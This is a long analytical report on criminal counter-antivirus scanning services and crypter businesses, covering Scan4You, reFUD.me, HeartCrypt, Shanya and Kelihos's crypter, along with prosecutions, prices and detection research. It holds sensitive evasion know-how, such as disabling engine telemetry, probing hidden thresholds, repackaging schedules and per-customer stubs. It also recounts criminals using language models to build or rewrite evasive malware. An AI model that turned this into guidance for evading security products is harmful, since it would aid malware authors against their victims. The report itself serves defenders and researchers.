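Peter Swire, an American law professor, tried to work out when secrecy is worth having. His *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) distinguishes first attacks from repeated ones and considers how much attackers learn from their attempts and tell each other. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* summarizes his later version of the argument, which is that secrecy doesn't help much against an attacker who can probe easily, and makes more sense if probing is "impossible, expensive, or pointless".

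Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, objected on the Full Disclosure mailing list that an attacker can run any program as many times as the attack requires. Swire replied that this isn't so if the program runs on somebody else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. In a modern antivirus product, Aitel is right about the engine on the customer's computer, and Swire's reply applies to the cloud service.

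A mass-market product's defences are also much the same in every copy, so an attacker who finds a gap in one can use it against millions of others. The Berkman Klein Center's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which outlines Swire's argument, lists such software among the cases where a defence has little "uniqueness". It would help if copies differed in ways the attacker couldn't foresee. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that if the training process makes a classifier's mistakes hard enough to predict, an attacker needs many queries to exploit them.

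A detector's secrets protect it for roughly as long as an attacker needs to uncover them, and the defender has some control over that time. If a threshold is hidden among a million positions, an attacker can find it with 20 yes-or-no answers. If the defender allows each person five queries a day and moves the threshold unpredictably every three days, the attacker gets 15 answers before having to start again, which still leaves about 30 possible positions. With four accounts that the defender can't connect, the same attacker gets all 20 answers and finds the threshold on the first day.

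## Scan4You and its rivals, 2009 to 2018

Scan4You was the largest business that told malware authors, for a fee, whether antivirus products detected their malware. Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs ran it from 2009 until their arrest in 2017. It is also the best documented of these businesses, because Trend Micro watched it for five years and American prosecutors took Bondars to trial.

*United States v. Ruslans Bondars* (Judge Diaz, 2020), the ruling on Bondars's appeal, describes the two men as childhood friends who worked together on several hacking schemes. Bondars, a software developer in Riga, designed the site and kept it running, while Martisevs promoted it and dealt with customers. According to Trend Micro, they had been active in cybercrime since at least 2006. They were involved with Eva Pharmacy, a spam operation that sold prescription drugs, and ran campaigns with banking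 malware. This past probably helped the business, since customers had to trust whoever received their unreleased malware.

### What fifteen cents bought

NetWitness (2010), a security company, published the news log from Scan4You's website. The service opened on 1 October 2009 with 16 antivirus engines and eventually had more than 35. Within three weeks of opening, it also let customers check whether a web address or domain appeared on blocklists, such as the one Google keeps for browsers. It recorded its 500,000th check on 23 February 2010, an average of about 3,400 a day. In March 2010 it began testing exploit packs.

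By the end of May 2010, somebody had apparently persuaded the domain registry to suspend Scan4You's web address. The site stayed online and the business suffered little harm, because the operators had routed the site through Gumblar, a criminal hosting network with at least 376 domains.

NetWitness found a subscription price of $25 a month. Scan4You later charged $30 a month for up to 100,000 scans, while a single scan still cost 15 cents. The subscription was cheaper for anyone who needed more than 200 scans a month, and a customer who used the whole allowance paid 0.03 cents per scan. One month's allowance would cover forty of the 2,500-scan blind searches in the worked example with 35 engines, so price hardly limited how many queries regular customers could make.

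Scan4You told customers that it had turned off the reporting functions in its copies of the antivirus engines. These functions send telemetry, data about what a security product has encountered, back to the product's maker. Krebs on Security quoted Scan4You naming two of them, Microsoft's SpyNet and ESET's ThreatSense.Net.

Customers could use Scan4You through its website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The API allowed other criminal products to include Scan4You's scans. The best-known of these products was Citadel, a toolkit for building malware that stole money from bank accounts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, Citadel's developer integrated the scanner into the toolkit. Buyers could therefore test their malware in the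 same toolkit they used to make it.

The Daily Beast's *Russian Pleads Guilty to Aiding Massive Hacks in U.S* explains that Martisevs also sold franchises, which let buyers open a scanning site for their own country on Scan4You's infrastructure. Trend Micro names Indetectables, which served Spanish speakers, and the German RazorScanner among the resellers. The British site reFUD.me also used Scan4You's API. Several apparent competitors were therefore selling the same results, so closing Scan4You would also close part of the market around it.

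### A large service with small takings

Trend Micro estimated from the number of scans and the price list that Scan4You could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013, and that this may later have doubled or tripled. Earning $15,000 would take 500 subscriptions or 100,000 single scans.

The court papers suggest much less. The Register's *Russian anti-antivirus security tester pleads guilty to certifying attack code* (2018) reported that Martisevs agreed in his guilty plea to give up more than $125,000 in profits from about eight years, or roughly $1,400 a month. Bondars received half of the proceeds, so if Martisevs received the other half, the two together made under $3,000 a month on average. The figures don't strictly contradict each other, because Trend Micro estimated the most that customers could have paid in one year, while the plea agreement covers one man's profits after expenses,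 a number that a defendant has reason to negotiate down. Still, the takings were probably well below $15,000 in most months.

Estimates of the number of customers vary as well. Voice of America reported a peak of more than 30,000 in 2016, while prosecutors said only that there were "at least thousands". If 30,000 customers had paid a total of $15,000 a month, each would have spent an average of 50 cents, enough for three single scans, so most of the accounts were probably idle or seldom used.

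Trend Micro pointed out that click fraud and bank fraud pay far better than running a counter-antivirus scanner. But Martisevs testified that he and Bondars also used Scan4You to test their own malware, so it may have been worth running even in months when it earned little.

### The address checks that reached Trend Micro

In 2012 Trend Micro's researchers were studying g01pack, an exploit kit that its owners did not sell openly. They noticed that minutes before an attack used one of the kit's web addresses, computers in Latvia checked whether Trend Micro's web reputation service already blocked it. The Tech Revolutionist's *A Five-Year Journey* (2018), which reproduces the company's own account, says the same computers were checking many other addresses too. Some of these were for Scan4You's own pages, which helped the researchers work out whose computers they were.

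Scan4You had kept its promise about files by turning off the reports that Trend Micro's engine would otherwise have sent about each file scan. The engine could still classify files without them. But to check a web address, Scan4You had to send it to Trend Micro, because a vendor's list of dangerous addresses changes constantly and is stored on the vendor's servers.

Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* attributes the leak to how Scan4You set up these checks. Two large rivals, VirusCheckMate and AVDetect, made the same mistake. An operator could have hidden the source of the checks by sending them through other people's computers, but the vendor would still have received the addresses being checked.

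A customer who checked an address learned only whether Trend Micro blocked it, but the check gave Trend Micro the address and showed that somebody wanted to know whether it was blocked, often just before a new campaign began. The company says that in many cases it could block a malicious domain before its owner used it. It doesn't say how many, and a customer who had paid for repeated checks might have noticed the block and moved to another address.

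Trend Micro published a table of these checks with a figure for each month but no unit. The figures are daily averages, and reading them as monthly totals would understate how much Scan4You was used. Trend Micro also published a count for every day from 31 December 2016 to 9 May 2017. The counts for January 2017 average 1,923, which is the monthly table's figure for February, and the averages for February, March and April match the next three entries. Each entry therefore seems to be the daily average for the previous month, so the table below moves the dates back by one month.

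| Month | Address checks per day |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | 2,708 |
| April 2014 | 3,050 |
| October 2015 | 462 |
| May 2016 | 300 |
| January 2017 | 1,923 |
| April 2017 | 3,674 |

On this reading, Scan4You sent about 59,600 address checks to Trend Micro in January 2017. Traffic had fallen by 90% between April 2014 and May 2016, then grew twelvefold in less than a year. It reached 9,657 checks on 5 May 2017, days before the service went offline. The low point came in the same year as the peak of 30,000 customers that Voice of America reported, which suggests that the customer figure counts everyone who had ever signed up, or that most customers were scanning only files. The table doesn't show how many files they scanned. The address checks may also be incomplete, since Trend Micro described its data on rival services in 2015 as a sample.

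The operators had left other traces. Bondars had registered control servers for his banking malware with a Gmail account that showed his real name and photograph, and he used the same photograph on Facebook. The phone number on Scan4You's WebMoney account matched one that Martisevs had used to register domains. Trend Micro contacted the FBI in spring 2014, and the investigation lasted another three years.

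### The damage prosecutors described

The best-known crime in the case was the November 2013 breach of Target, a large American retailer that prosecutors did not name in their announcements. Thieves took about 40 million card numbers and some 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details, and the breach cost Target about $292 million.

According to Martisevs's plea papers, the hackers submitted versions of their card-stealing program to Scan4You four times in two weeks (60 cents in total at the list price), then deployed it over the Black Friday weekend.

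It is harder to tell how much those scans contributed to the theft. The Los Angeles Times' *Hacker linked to Target data breach gets 14 years in prison* (2018) reported testimony that the hackers hadn't used Scan4You to get into Target's network or take the data. A Verizon expert who had helped investigate the breach thought the tested files were probably used to find where Target stored payment information. That step would still have been necessary for the theft, but it differs from the one the plea papers describe. Bondars also argued that the hackers had run the malware through a mainstream scanner, and that Target's own security system had detected the intrusion but nobody acted on it. If so, the attack might have succeeded without Scan4You. The four submissions are good evidence that the hackers found the service useful, but they can't establish that the theft depended on it.

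Citadel did more damage overall, infecting over 11 million computers and causing more than $500 million in fraud losses. Scan4You's part in Citadel was more lasting, because the scanner was built into the toolkit. But Citadel's users also needed ways to infect computers and move stolen money, and the $500 million covers losses from the whole operation.

A third customer, whom the plea papers call "ZS", tested a keylogger, a program that records what somebody types. ZS sold it to more than 3,000 people, who apparently infected over 16,000 computers with it. This case may represent the ordinary trade better than the Target case does, because one developer tested one product and thousands of buyers benefited without using a CAV service themselves. The alleged co-conspirators also included a malware developer in Great Falls, Virginia, according to the Associated Press' *Trial set for Latvian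 accused of running malware operation* (2018).

### From a Latvian train to a Virginia courtroom

Martisevs lived in Moscow, out of reach of American prosecutors, until he travelled to Latvia in April 2017. Officers took him off a train at the border, and the Russian government called his arrest a kidnapping. Latvia soon extradited him and Bondars to the United States. Scan4You closed in May.

In March 2018 Martisevs pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to aiding and abetting computer intrusion, and agreed to testify against Bondars. The charges carried maximum prison terms of five and ten years, but The Daily Beast expected the plea agreement to limit his sentence to about 30 months.

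Bondars went to trial in Alexandria, Virginia. On 16 May 2018, after five days, the jury convicted him on three counts:

- conspiracy to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking
- conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which is fraud by electronic communication
- aiding and abetting computer intrusion with intent to cause damage

The jury found that he had agreed to help with fraud, but acquitted him of aiding and abetting wire fraud itself, evidently because it did not think prosecutors had proved that he aided a particular fraud.

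Bondars faced a maximum sentence of 35 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service*. On 21 September 2018, Judge Liam O'Grady sentenced him to 14 years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. Bondars told the court that he felt ashamed of what some users had done, and that Scan4You had started small and grown very quickly. The judge replied that there was "zero chance" Bondars hadn't known about the harm.

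O'Grady also put the loss at $20.5 billion. This is about 26 times the combined losses reported for Target and Citadel, and nobody had shown that victims lost that much. The number probably comes from the federal sentencing guidelines, which count every stolen payment card as a loss of at least $500, whether or not anyone uses it. Forty million cards at $500 each make $20 billion, and Citadel's $500 million would account for the rest. The higher figure may not have affected the sentence much, because the guidelines' highest loss band began at $550 million, and the reported losses from the two cases already exceeded that.

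### When a scanner becomes a crime

Bondars's lawyers said that he had built a tool with lawful uses and wasn't responsible for what customers did with it. They argued that every online business has some illegitimate users and that a conviction would put all such businesses at risk. The prosecutor Kellen Dwyer answered in his sentencing argument that charging the maker of such a product was not unusual and that "malware often has theoretical lawful uses."

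The Justice Department distinguished Scan4You from lawful scanners mainly because Scan4You promised to share nothing with antivirus companies, while lawful services tell their users that they do share.

Confidentiality can't be the whole distinction between Scan4You and VirusTotal, because VirusTotal now sells confidential scans too. A promise of secrecy is evidence of a service's purpose, but weak evidence on its own. The convictions rested on much more. Bondars and Martisevs had used aliases, advertised on hacking forums and carried advertisements for malware on their own site, whose banner offered an "Anonymous Virus and Malware Scan". Prosecutors also had years of their private messages, including some from before Scan4You opened, which the judge admitted as evidence of intent.

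In 2013 Martisevs told Bondars that American authorities were investigating the service, and Bondars answered that they needed to be discreet. Later Martisevs sent him news of a partner's arrest in Britain and an article that called Scan4You perhaps the best-known counter-antivirus service. "They exposed us big time right here," he wrote. The two discussed scaling back but carried on as usual.

Bondars appealed, and a three-judge panel of the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the convictions on 10 January 2020. He argued, among other things, that the trial judge should have explicitly told the jury that selling something to a criminal doesn't by itself make the seller part of the buyer's conspiracy. Judge Diaz answered that the jury instructions had covered the point by requiring a deliberate agreement to pursue a criminal purpose. The conspiracy charge also didn't depend on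 customers, since Bondars had plainly made such an agreement with Martisevs.

Aiding and abetting was the harder charge for prosecutors, because Bondars said he had never communicated with customers and knew nothing of their plans. The charge requires an act that helps a crime and an intention to help it. Creating and selling the scanner was clearly such an act. To establish intention, Diaz relied on a 1985 case about a man who sold blank plastic cards to middlemen, who turned them into counterfeit credit cards. The blanks were legal, and the man never used a counterfeit himself, but he kept supplying the blanks knowing what they were for. The court inferred that he intended that use, and Diaz drew the same inference about Scan4You.

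Bondars pointed instead to a 1992 case in which the owner and an employee of a garden supply shop were charged with conspiring to help customers grow marijuana. That indictment failed because it didn't allege that the defendants knew of an actual crime and intended to further it. Diaz found that the jury in Bondars's case had received clear instructions on both points. He added that a conspirator need not know who all the other conspirators are. Otherwise an operator could protect himself by never asking for names, which would be easy for a service that sells anonymity.

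The ruling leaves some room for a different result in another case. It is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts in the circuit. Diaz also didn't decide whether a conspiracy to aid and abet requires somebody to have committed the underlying crime, because the convictions had other valid grounds. A scanner that promised secrecy, sold mainly to software companies and closed the accounts of criminals it discovered would be much harder to prosecute, because prosecutors would have neither the forum advertisements nor messages about avoiding the police.

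At the trial, an FBI agent testified that he had identified Bondars through court orders and the contents of email accounts, but conceded under cross-examination that he "may have" relied on information from Trend Micro. Bondars claimed that the company had improperly accessed Scan4You's administration page and given the FBI what it found there. He wanted to use this to show that people had a legitimate need for anonymous scanning. The trial judge let his lawyer question the agent at length but not suggest that the FBI had broken the law. The appeal court approved of that limit but didn't rule on whether Trend Micro had accessed the page. If the claim was true, the company had a source of information besides the address checks it has described in public.

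### reFUD.me and the customers in Europe

Britain dealt with a Scan4You reseller more quickly and under a simpler law. Goncalo Esteves, who called himself KillaMuvz, ran reFUD.me from Colchester while studying computing. SecurityWeek reports that the site opened in February 2015 and claimed 1.2 million scans by the time it closed that November. It checked files against 40 antivirus products, according to SC Media's *KillaMuvz pleads guilty to being a sophisticated malware operator*. At Scan4You's bulk price, 1.2 million scans would have cost about $360. Esteves may have paid a different rate for the API, but a reseller needed very little money to start.

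Esteves also sold crypters and gave customers technical support. The National Crime Agency, Britain's police force for serious and organised crime, began investigating him with Trend Micro in July 2015 and arrested him in November. He pleaded guilty in January 2018, and on 15 February Blackfriars Crown Court sentenced him to two years in prison. (Trend Micro gives January as the date of the sentence, but that was the plea.)

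His earnings are as uncertain as those of Scan4You's owners. The Register's *Essex black hat behind Cryptex and reFUD gets two years behind bars* (2018) cited an estimate of half a million pounds from Bitcoin. Vice's *The Hacker Training Ground in Suburban Essex* reported that police told the court he had laundered a little over £11,000, and noted that many of his Bitcoin deals were untraceable. The larger figure would also include his crypter sales and perhaps gains in the price of Bitcoin.

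Two of the three charges against Esteves came under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act (Enterprise Times, 2018), and the third was money laundering. Section 3A makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply an article intended for use in computer misuse offences. British prosecutors could therefore charge the sale of hacking tools directly, whereas the Americans had to connect Bondars to his customers' crimes through conspiracy and aiding and abetting. Those crimes, including a theft of 40 million card numbers, then counted towards his sentence. This helps explain why Bondars received a sentence seven times as long as Esteves's, as do the size of his service and Esteves's guilty plea.

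German police targeted customers as well as operators. In April 2016, in an investigation called Neuland, they arrested a 22-year-old man and searched the homes and offices of 170 other suspects connected with a CAV service and a crypter service. SecurityWeek reports that the suspects' average age was 23. The arrested man may have been the owner of RazorScanner, whose arrest Trend Micro dates to the same month. In a second round, between 5 and 9 June 2017, police in six European countries arrested six suspected customers and interviewed 36, according to Security Affairs' *European police target anti-malware detection services and their customers*.

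### Where Scan4You's customers went

When Scan4You closed, VirusCheckMate was the only major CAV service left, and Trend Micro expected many customers to move there. Trend Micro could test this because VirusCheckMate's address checks also reached its servers, and the number of checks didn't grow noticeably after May 2017. It concluded on one page that most of Scan4You's customers had apparently stopped using CAV services altogether, and more cautiously on another that they had stopped using public ones.

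The evidence suggests only that Scan4You's customers did not take their address checks to VirusCheckMate in large numbers. Customers who scanned only files could have moved there when Scan4You closed without Trend Micro noticing, because VirusCheckMate, like Scan4You, had switched off reports about file scans. Others may have gone to smaller services. Trend Micro also did not publish the size of VirusCheckMate's traffic, so it isn't clear how many new customers it would have taken to produce a noticeable increase.

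Customers could also have started testing on their own computers. A reader of Krebs on Security had commented in 2010 that anyone able to write malware could probably automate such tests, and would be safer doing so than trusting a stranger. The arrests strengthened that argument by showing that an operator's records could end up with the police. Skilled groups would have found this easiest, while beginners who had relied on a 15-cent scan were more likely to give up testing or look for another seller.

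Some customers probably did stop. The June 2017 arrests came only weeks after Scan4You disappeared and targeted people who had merely bought scans or crypting. If activity on VirusCheckMate stayed low because buyers were afraid, the European police deserve part of the credit. But that fear may not last, and Trend Micro published its conclusion only a year after the closure. The Los Angeles Times reported that similar services were still easy to find online when Bondars was sentenced in September 2018, and prosecutors themselves said that Scan4You had inspired copycats.

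## Crypters and the people who sell them

When a CAV service closes, its customers can no longer test files there, but they can still disguise them with crypters, which many criminals buy from specialists. Some sellers, including the owner of reFUD.me, offered both testing and crypters. Disguising a file costs far more than testing it. In 2024 one seller charged $20 to repackage a single file, enough for 133 scans at Scan4You's price.

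### What a crypter changes

A crypter encrypts the stored copy of a program but doesn't change what the program does. Some crypters also hide the result inside a legitimate program and keep that program's name and version number.

A computer can't run encrypted data, so the routine the crypter added must first decrypt the program in memory. A security product that monitors running programs may detect this step or the program's later actions, such as stealing saved passwords.

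The security company Sophos first came across HeartCrypt, the crypter that cost $20 per file, in March 2024, when its product raised an alert about code that appeared in memory while a file was running. According to Sophos' *HeartCrypt’s wholesale impersonation effort* (2025), the file was a component of CCleaner, a well-known Windows cleanup program, into which somebody had inserted malicious code. The file's version information was valid.

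Some sellers claim to have solved this problem too. The seller of Shanya, a crypter that appeared on criminal forums in late 2024, promised that security products would not detect the restored program in memory. Sophos' *Inside Shanya, a packer-as-a-service fueling modern attacks* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this. A free memory-scanning tool flagged the part of memory that Shanya had altered. Ransomware groups also used Shanya to disguise "EDR killers", programs that try to shut down security products before the ransomware starts. (Endpoint detection and response, or EDR, software records what programs do on a computer and reports it to the vendor or the owner.) The groups would have had little reason to use EDR killers if a crypter could keep ransomware undetected while it encrypted files.

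### How often malware changed its disguise

Some of the most detailed figures on how often criminals replace their files come from 2010. In *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues studied services that install a client's malware on other people's computers for a fee. Infecting a thousand computers cost $100 to $180 in the countries with the most demand, such as the United States and Britain, and as little as $7 in the least popular regions.

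The researchers wrote programs that imitated the services' download software. From August 2010 to February 2011, they repeatedly asked four services for whatever malware they were distributing. (One of the four had also traded as Gangsta Bucks, the group that showed its partners how many antivirus products detected its trojan.) The requests came from 15 countries and returned more than a million files, of which 9,153 were distinct. The researchers ran the files on an isolated network and sorted them into families by the traffic they produced.

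In August 2010, the average family changed its file at least once every 11 days. The table shows six of the ten families the researchers downloaded most often. It leaves out malware kits because several independent owners might have been changing their own copies.

| Family | Purpose | Distinct files in August 2010 | Average days between changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitysuite | Fake antivirus | 100 | 0.4 |
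| Hiloti | Installing other malware | 43 | 0.8 |
| Rustock | Spam | 15 | 2.1 |
| Gleishug | Click fraud | 15 | 3.6 |
| Nuseek | Click fraud | 2 | 14.1 |
| An unnamed family | Unknown | 1 | 28.2 |

The average for all ten was 6.5 days, but the last two families in the table raise it a lot. The median was about three days.

These intervals show how much work some criminals thought was worth doing. Fake-antivirus sellers, who tracked their detection rates closely, did the most. The intervals don't measure how long each file stayed undetected. Securitysuite's owners may have replaced their file twice a day on a fixed schedule, whether or not any product had started to detect it, and Nuseek's owners may have kept distributing a file that several products already flagged.

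By early 2011 at least one service had automated this work. Caballero and colleagues asked the Zlob service for the same partner's program 27 times in a row and received 27 files. All of them worked and were the same size, but each had a different hash, so a hash signature made from one download would not have matched the next.

The network traffic changed much more slowly. Signatures that the researchers wrote from August's traffic matched 92% of that month's downloads, 86% of September's and 77% of October's. These percentages include repeat downloads of popular malware, and the signatures classified only 36% of the distinct files. Caballero and colleagues point out that one unrecognised program could account for many of the remaining files if its owner repackaged it often.

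### How one customer's file can expose another's

Antivirus engines can start to detect a crypted file even if no vendor has ever seen it. Files from the same crypter usually share a component, such as the routine that restores the original program. Once a vendor recognises that component, its engine can flag malware from all of the crypter's customers.

Check Point Research reported that about 13% of the malicious programs sent by email between August and October 2019 used one type of crypter, which included the publicly sold service CypherIT. CypherIT's sellers promised fully undetected files, but an antivirus vendor that learned to recognise this type of crypter could have detected about one in eight of the emailed programs without knowing what was inside them.

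HeartCrypt is a more recent example. For Unit 42's *Crypted Hearts* (2024), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks looked for byte patterns that HeartCrypt's files shared. They used these to find thousands of samples, some from before the service opened, and extracted the hidden malware from every sample that contained any. The files looked quite different to victims because HeartCrypt had used more than 300 legitimate programs as cover.

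An antivirus vendor can be stricter with a criminal crypter than with an ordinary packer. Honest software companies don't use criminal crypters, so a detection that covers all of a crypter's files should cause few false positives. With HeartCrypt, which inserts code into legitimate programs, the vendor still has to make sure the detection flags the inserted code and not the program around it.

Sharing a routine can greatly shorten its life, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 customers use the same routine, and each has a 1% chance per day that a vendor analyses one of their files and learns to recognise the routine. The chance that the routine survives the day is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it lasts a little over a day and a half on average. With the same 1% risk, a routine that only one customer uses would last about 100 days on average. The real risks are unknown and differ between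 customers, but a careful criminal has reason to avoid sharing a routine with a careless one.

This explains why sellers offer exclusivity. Shanya's seller promised every customer their own "(relatively) unique" routine with a different encryption method. Customers can't easily check how unique their routine is, and varying one routine slightly for each buyer is less work for the seller than writing a new one each time. Antivirus vendors may also find something that all the variations share. Sophos had developed detections for Shanya's files by December 2025.

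### What customers pay for

Crypter customers buy continued maintenance as much as software. Criminals can write their own crypters but often find it difficult or time-consuming to keep them fully undetected, according to the antivirus company ESET (2023). A seller can spread this work over many customers.

According to SonicWall, the sellers of a crypter called Horus Protector tracked which antivirus products detected their files and posted updates in a Telegram group. They also searched VirusTotal for the hashes of their files. A hash search can show that someone else has already uploaded a file, and it doesn't require the sellers to upload the file themselves.

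Sellers also follow security research. HeartCrypt's developers adopted a method of recognising Microsoft Defender's emulator 15 days after a security company described the same method in other malware, and they apparently learned it from that description. Researchers have to publish some details so that other defenders can use them, but crypter sellers can use them too.

A seller has to find out whether an engine is detecting the disguise or the malware inside it. Sophos found HeartCrypt files that contained only a harmless program that displayed a message, and thinks the developer made them to test security products. If an engine flags such a file, it must be detecting the disguise. Unit 42 identified 8.7% of the programs it extracted as developer tests. Both companies obtained copies, so the developer's tests did not stay private. Sophos also thinks some of the computers on which it detected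 Shanya belonged to people testing the crypter.

Prices depend on the number and type of files, the length of the service and the seller's reputation, according to Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company. Sellers can charge more if they promise fully undetected files, and they support the promise with results from multi-engine scanners. These results soon go out of date, so a buyer probably relies more on the seller's willingness to repackage the file.

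*International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* (2025), from Recorded Future's news service, The Record, reported that police had seized several websites, including Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru. It put the usual price of crypting at $15 to $1,000. HeartCrypt charged $20, near the bottom of that range. Its customers sent their malware to the operator through a private messaging service and received a disguised copy.

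Even a very small attack could justify that price. Sophos found that 39 different visitors, probably including some malware analysts, had opened the link used in a HeartCrypt campaign against people in Italy. If the attackers bought one file for the campaign, they paid about 50 cents per visitor to disguise the malware.

### Counts from three antivirus companies

Antivirus companies have published figures for three large crypters, but they counted different things.

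| Crypter | On the market since | What the company counted | Malware inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceCryptor | 2016 | 240,000 detections on the computers of more than 80,000 ESET customers, 2021 and 2022 | RedLine Stealer, SmokeLoader and dozens of others |
| HeartCrypt | February 2024 | More than 2,000 malicious programs from about 45 families in eight months (Unit 42) | Remcos, Rhadamanthys, LummaStealer |
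| Shanya | Late 2024 | Attacks by four ransomware groups, April to November 2025 (Sophos) | EDR killers, CastleRAT, StealC |

ESET's 240,000 detections, about three per affected customer, include repeated detections on one computer and copies of one file on many computers. Unit 42 counted programs that criminals had disguised, each of which could have reached one victim or thousands. AceCryptor was therefore not necessarily 120 times as popular as HeartCrypt.

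The counts also leave out any file that got past the company's products unnoticed. An increase may mean that criminals are using a crypter more, or that the company has become better at recognising it. ESET's *AceCryptor attacks on the rise, target Central Europe, Balkans, and Spain* (2024) reported that detections tripled between the first and second halves of 2023. More attacks are the likelier explanation here, since criminals who spread Remcos, a program for controlling computers remotely, had recently started using AceCryptor.

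ESET did not know what AceCryptor cost, but HeartCrypt's income is easier to estimate. If customers paid $20 for each of the 2,000 programs, the operator took in $40,000, or $5,000 a month. The total would be higher if Unit 42 missed many files, and lower if the operator gave discounts or some of the programs were tests.

HeartCrypt stayed in use after researchers had described it in detail. Between December 2024 and mid-November 2025, MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection, received 86 files that matched Unit 42's detection rule. This count would miss later versions if the developers changed the patterns that the rule matches. MITRE ATT&CK (2026), a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, added an entry on HeartCrypt in April 2026. By then ransomware groups had other choices, and Sophos thought that Shanya had partly replaced HeartCrypt among these groups.

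### Koshkin and the Kelihos botnet

Oleg Koshkin, a Russian living in Estonia, ran Crypt4U.com, fud.bz and other websites that promised to hide malware from nearly every major antivirus product. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Convicted of Charges Relating to Kelihos Botnet* (2021), he worked with a large customer, Peter Levashov, who operated the Kelihos botnet. Levashov used this network of infected computers to send spam, steal passwords and distribute ransomware.

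Koshkin and Levashov developed a system that could repackage Kelihos several times a day, which Levashov needed because he distributed the malware through multiple partners. Prosecutors said Kelihos relied on the crypting service from 2014 until Levashov's arrest in April 2017 (reproduced in Dissent, 2021, *Russian National Sentenced for Providing Crypting Service for Kelihos Botnet*). In the four months before the arrest, Kelihos infected about 200,000 computers.

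SC Media reported that a criminal complaint put Koshkin's income at nearly $3,000 a month over those three years, a little over $100,000 in total. If all of it came from Levashov and paid for three new files a day, each file cost about $33, not far from HeartCrypt's price in 2024. At the infection rate of the last four months, crypting would have cost him about six cents per infected computer.

American authorities arrested Koshkin in California in September 2019. On 15 June 2021 a jury in Hartford, Connecticut, convicted him of conspiracy and of aiding and abetting computer fraud. He faced up to 15 years in prison, and in December the court sentenced him to four. His co-defendant, Pavel Tsurkan, admitted his part in Crypt4U the day after Koshkin's conviction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Estonia Admits Operating "Crypting" Service to Conceal Kelihos Botnet* (2021).

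Koshkin received a longer sentence than his customer, Levashov. Levashov had pleaded guilty, and in July 2021 a judge sentenced him to the 33 months he had already served, SecurityWeek reported. Koshkin had gone to trial, which may account for much of the difference.

The prosecutors used the same legal theory against Koshkin as they had against Ruslans Bondars of Scan4You, but this case was easier to make. Koshkin had built a custom service with the operator of a particular botnet, so he could hardly claim, as Bondars did, to know nothing of his customers' plans.

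### The Romanian and Kyiv arrests

In November 2020 Romanian police and foreign partners announced the arrest of two people suspected of running two crypters, CyberSeal and Dataprotector. The pair allegedly also ran Cyberscan, a CAV service, which would have let customers disguise a file and test it with the same seller. HSToday reported that more than 1,560 criminals had bought the crypters and used them for ransomware, password stealers and programs for controlling other people's computers.

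Hackread's *Malware service operators arrested; offered antivirus bypassing tools* lists prices of $40 to $300 for crypting and $7 to $40 for scanning. *Two suspects arrested for managing malware encryption services* (2020), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says the licences included regular updates and customer support. Police searched homes in Bucharest and Craiova and shut down servers in Romania, Norway and the United States.

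The published figures suggest that the two made less than the fortune alleged in PortSwigger's *All crypting kingpins cuffed* (2020). If each of the 1,560 customers had bought one licence at the highest price, the pair would have taken in $468,000 in the ten years since they started selling crypters, or about $47,000 a year between them. Renewals would raise this figure, and sales of cheaper licences would lower it.

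The man arrested in Kyiv in 2024 seems to have had fewer and more dangerous customers. Ukrainian police said that the 28-year-old developed crypters for people connected with the ransomware groups Conti and LockBit, who paid him in cryptocurrency. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Cyber police in Kyiv expose accomplice of Russian hackers* (2024), he disguised Conti's ransomware as harmless files. In late 2021 attackers used the disguised ransomware to encrypt a company's data in the Netherlands and Belgium, then demanded a ransom.

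Dark Reading's *LockBit & Conti Ransomware Hacker Busted in Ukraine* reported that police arrested him on 18 April 2024 and that he faced up to 15 years in prison. Ukraine did not announce the case until June. The Record's *Ukrainian police identify suspected affiliate of Conti, LockBit groups* (2024) quotes Dutch police as saying the arrest was part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against the services that cybercriminals depend on. Investigators were still examining his devices at the time, and the police statements are accusations, not court findings.

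His work could have contributed to a great deal of damage. Conti attacked more than 1,000 victims and collected at least $150 million in ransom, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Pleads Guilty to Wire Fraud Conspiracy*, which concerns a different defendant. But in their announcement, the police in Kyiv connected him to only one attack, so it isn't clear how much of Conti's malware he disguised.

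### Language models and new variants

Criminals have tried using language models to rewrite malware into new variants. New variants alone would add little, since in 2011 Zlob could already supply a new file for every download. A model would help criminals more if it let people who couldn't write a crypter make one, or if its variants had less in common with each other than files from an ordinary crypter do.

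The first possibility had some support by August 2025, when Anthropic reported that a seller in Britain had used its model Claude to develop ransomware with features for evading detection. The seller offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought this person could not have built the main components without the model. The asking prices don't show how well the malware evaded antivirus products.

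Google's threat intelligence group described an attempt at the second in November 2025. An experimental program called PROMPTFLUX sent requests to Google's Gemini model for new code that antivirus products would not recognise. One version was supposed to rewrite itself completely every hour. The program was still under development, and Google saw no evidence that it could break into a victim's computer or network. A program that has to contact an AI company for each new version gives that company a chance to notice and cut off its access, as Google did.

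Models have improved a lot since then, so these early results are weak evidence of what a skilled criminal could do with one at the end of 2026. If a model can rewrite the malicious program itself, there may be no shared restoring routine for vendors to recognise, and one customer's mistake would no longer expose the others. But every rewritten file would still be new to a cloud scan, and the program would still have to steal the passwords or encrypt the files while a security product monitored it.

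## Private test labs and the seizure of AVCheck, 2019 to 2026

A counter-antivirus service like Scan4You could show customers which engines flagged a file, but not how a security product would react when the file ran. To learn that, customers had to run the file on a computer with a working copy of the product.

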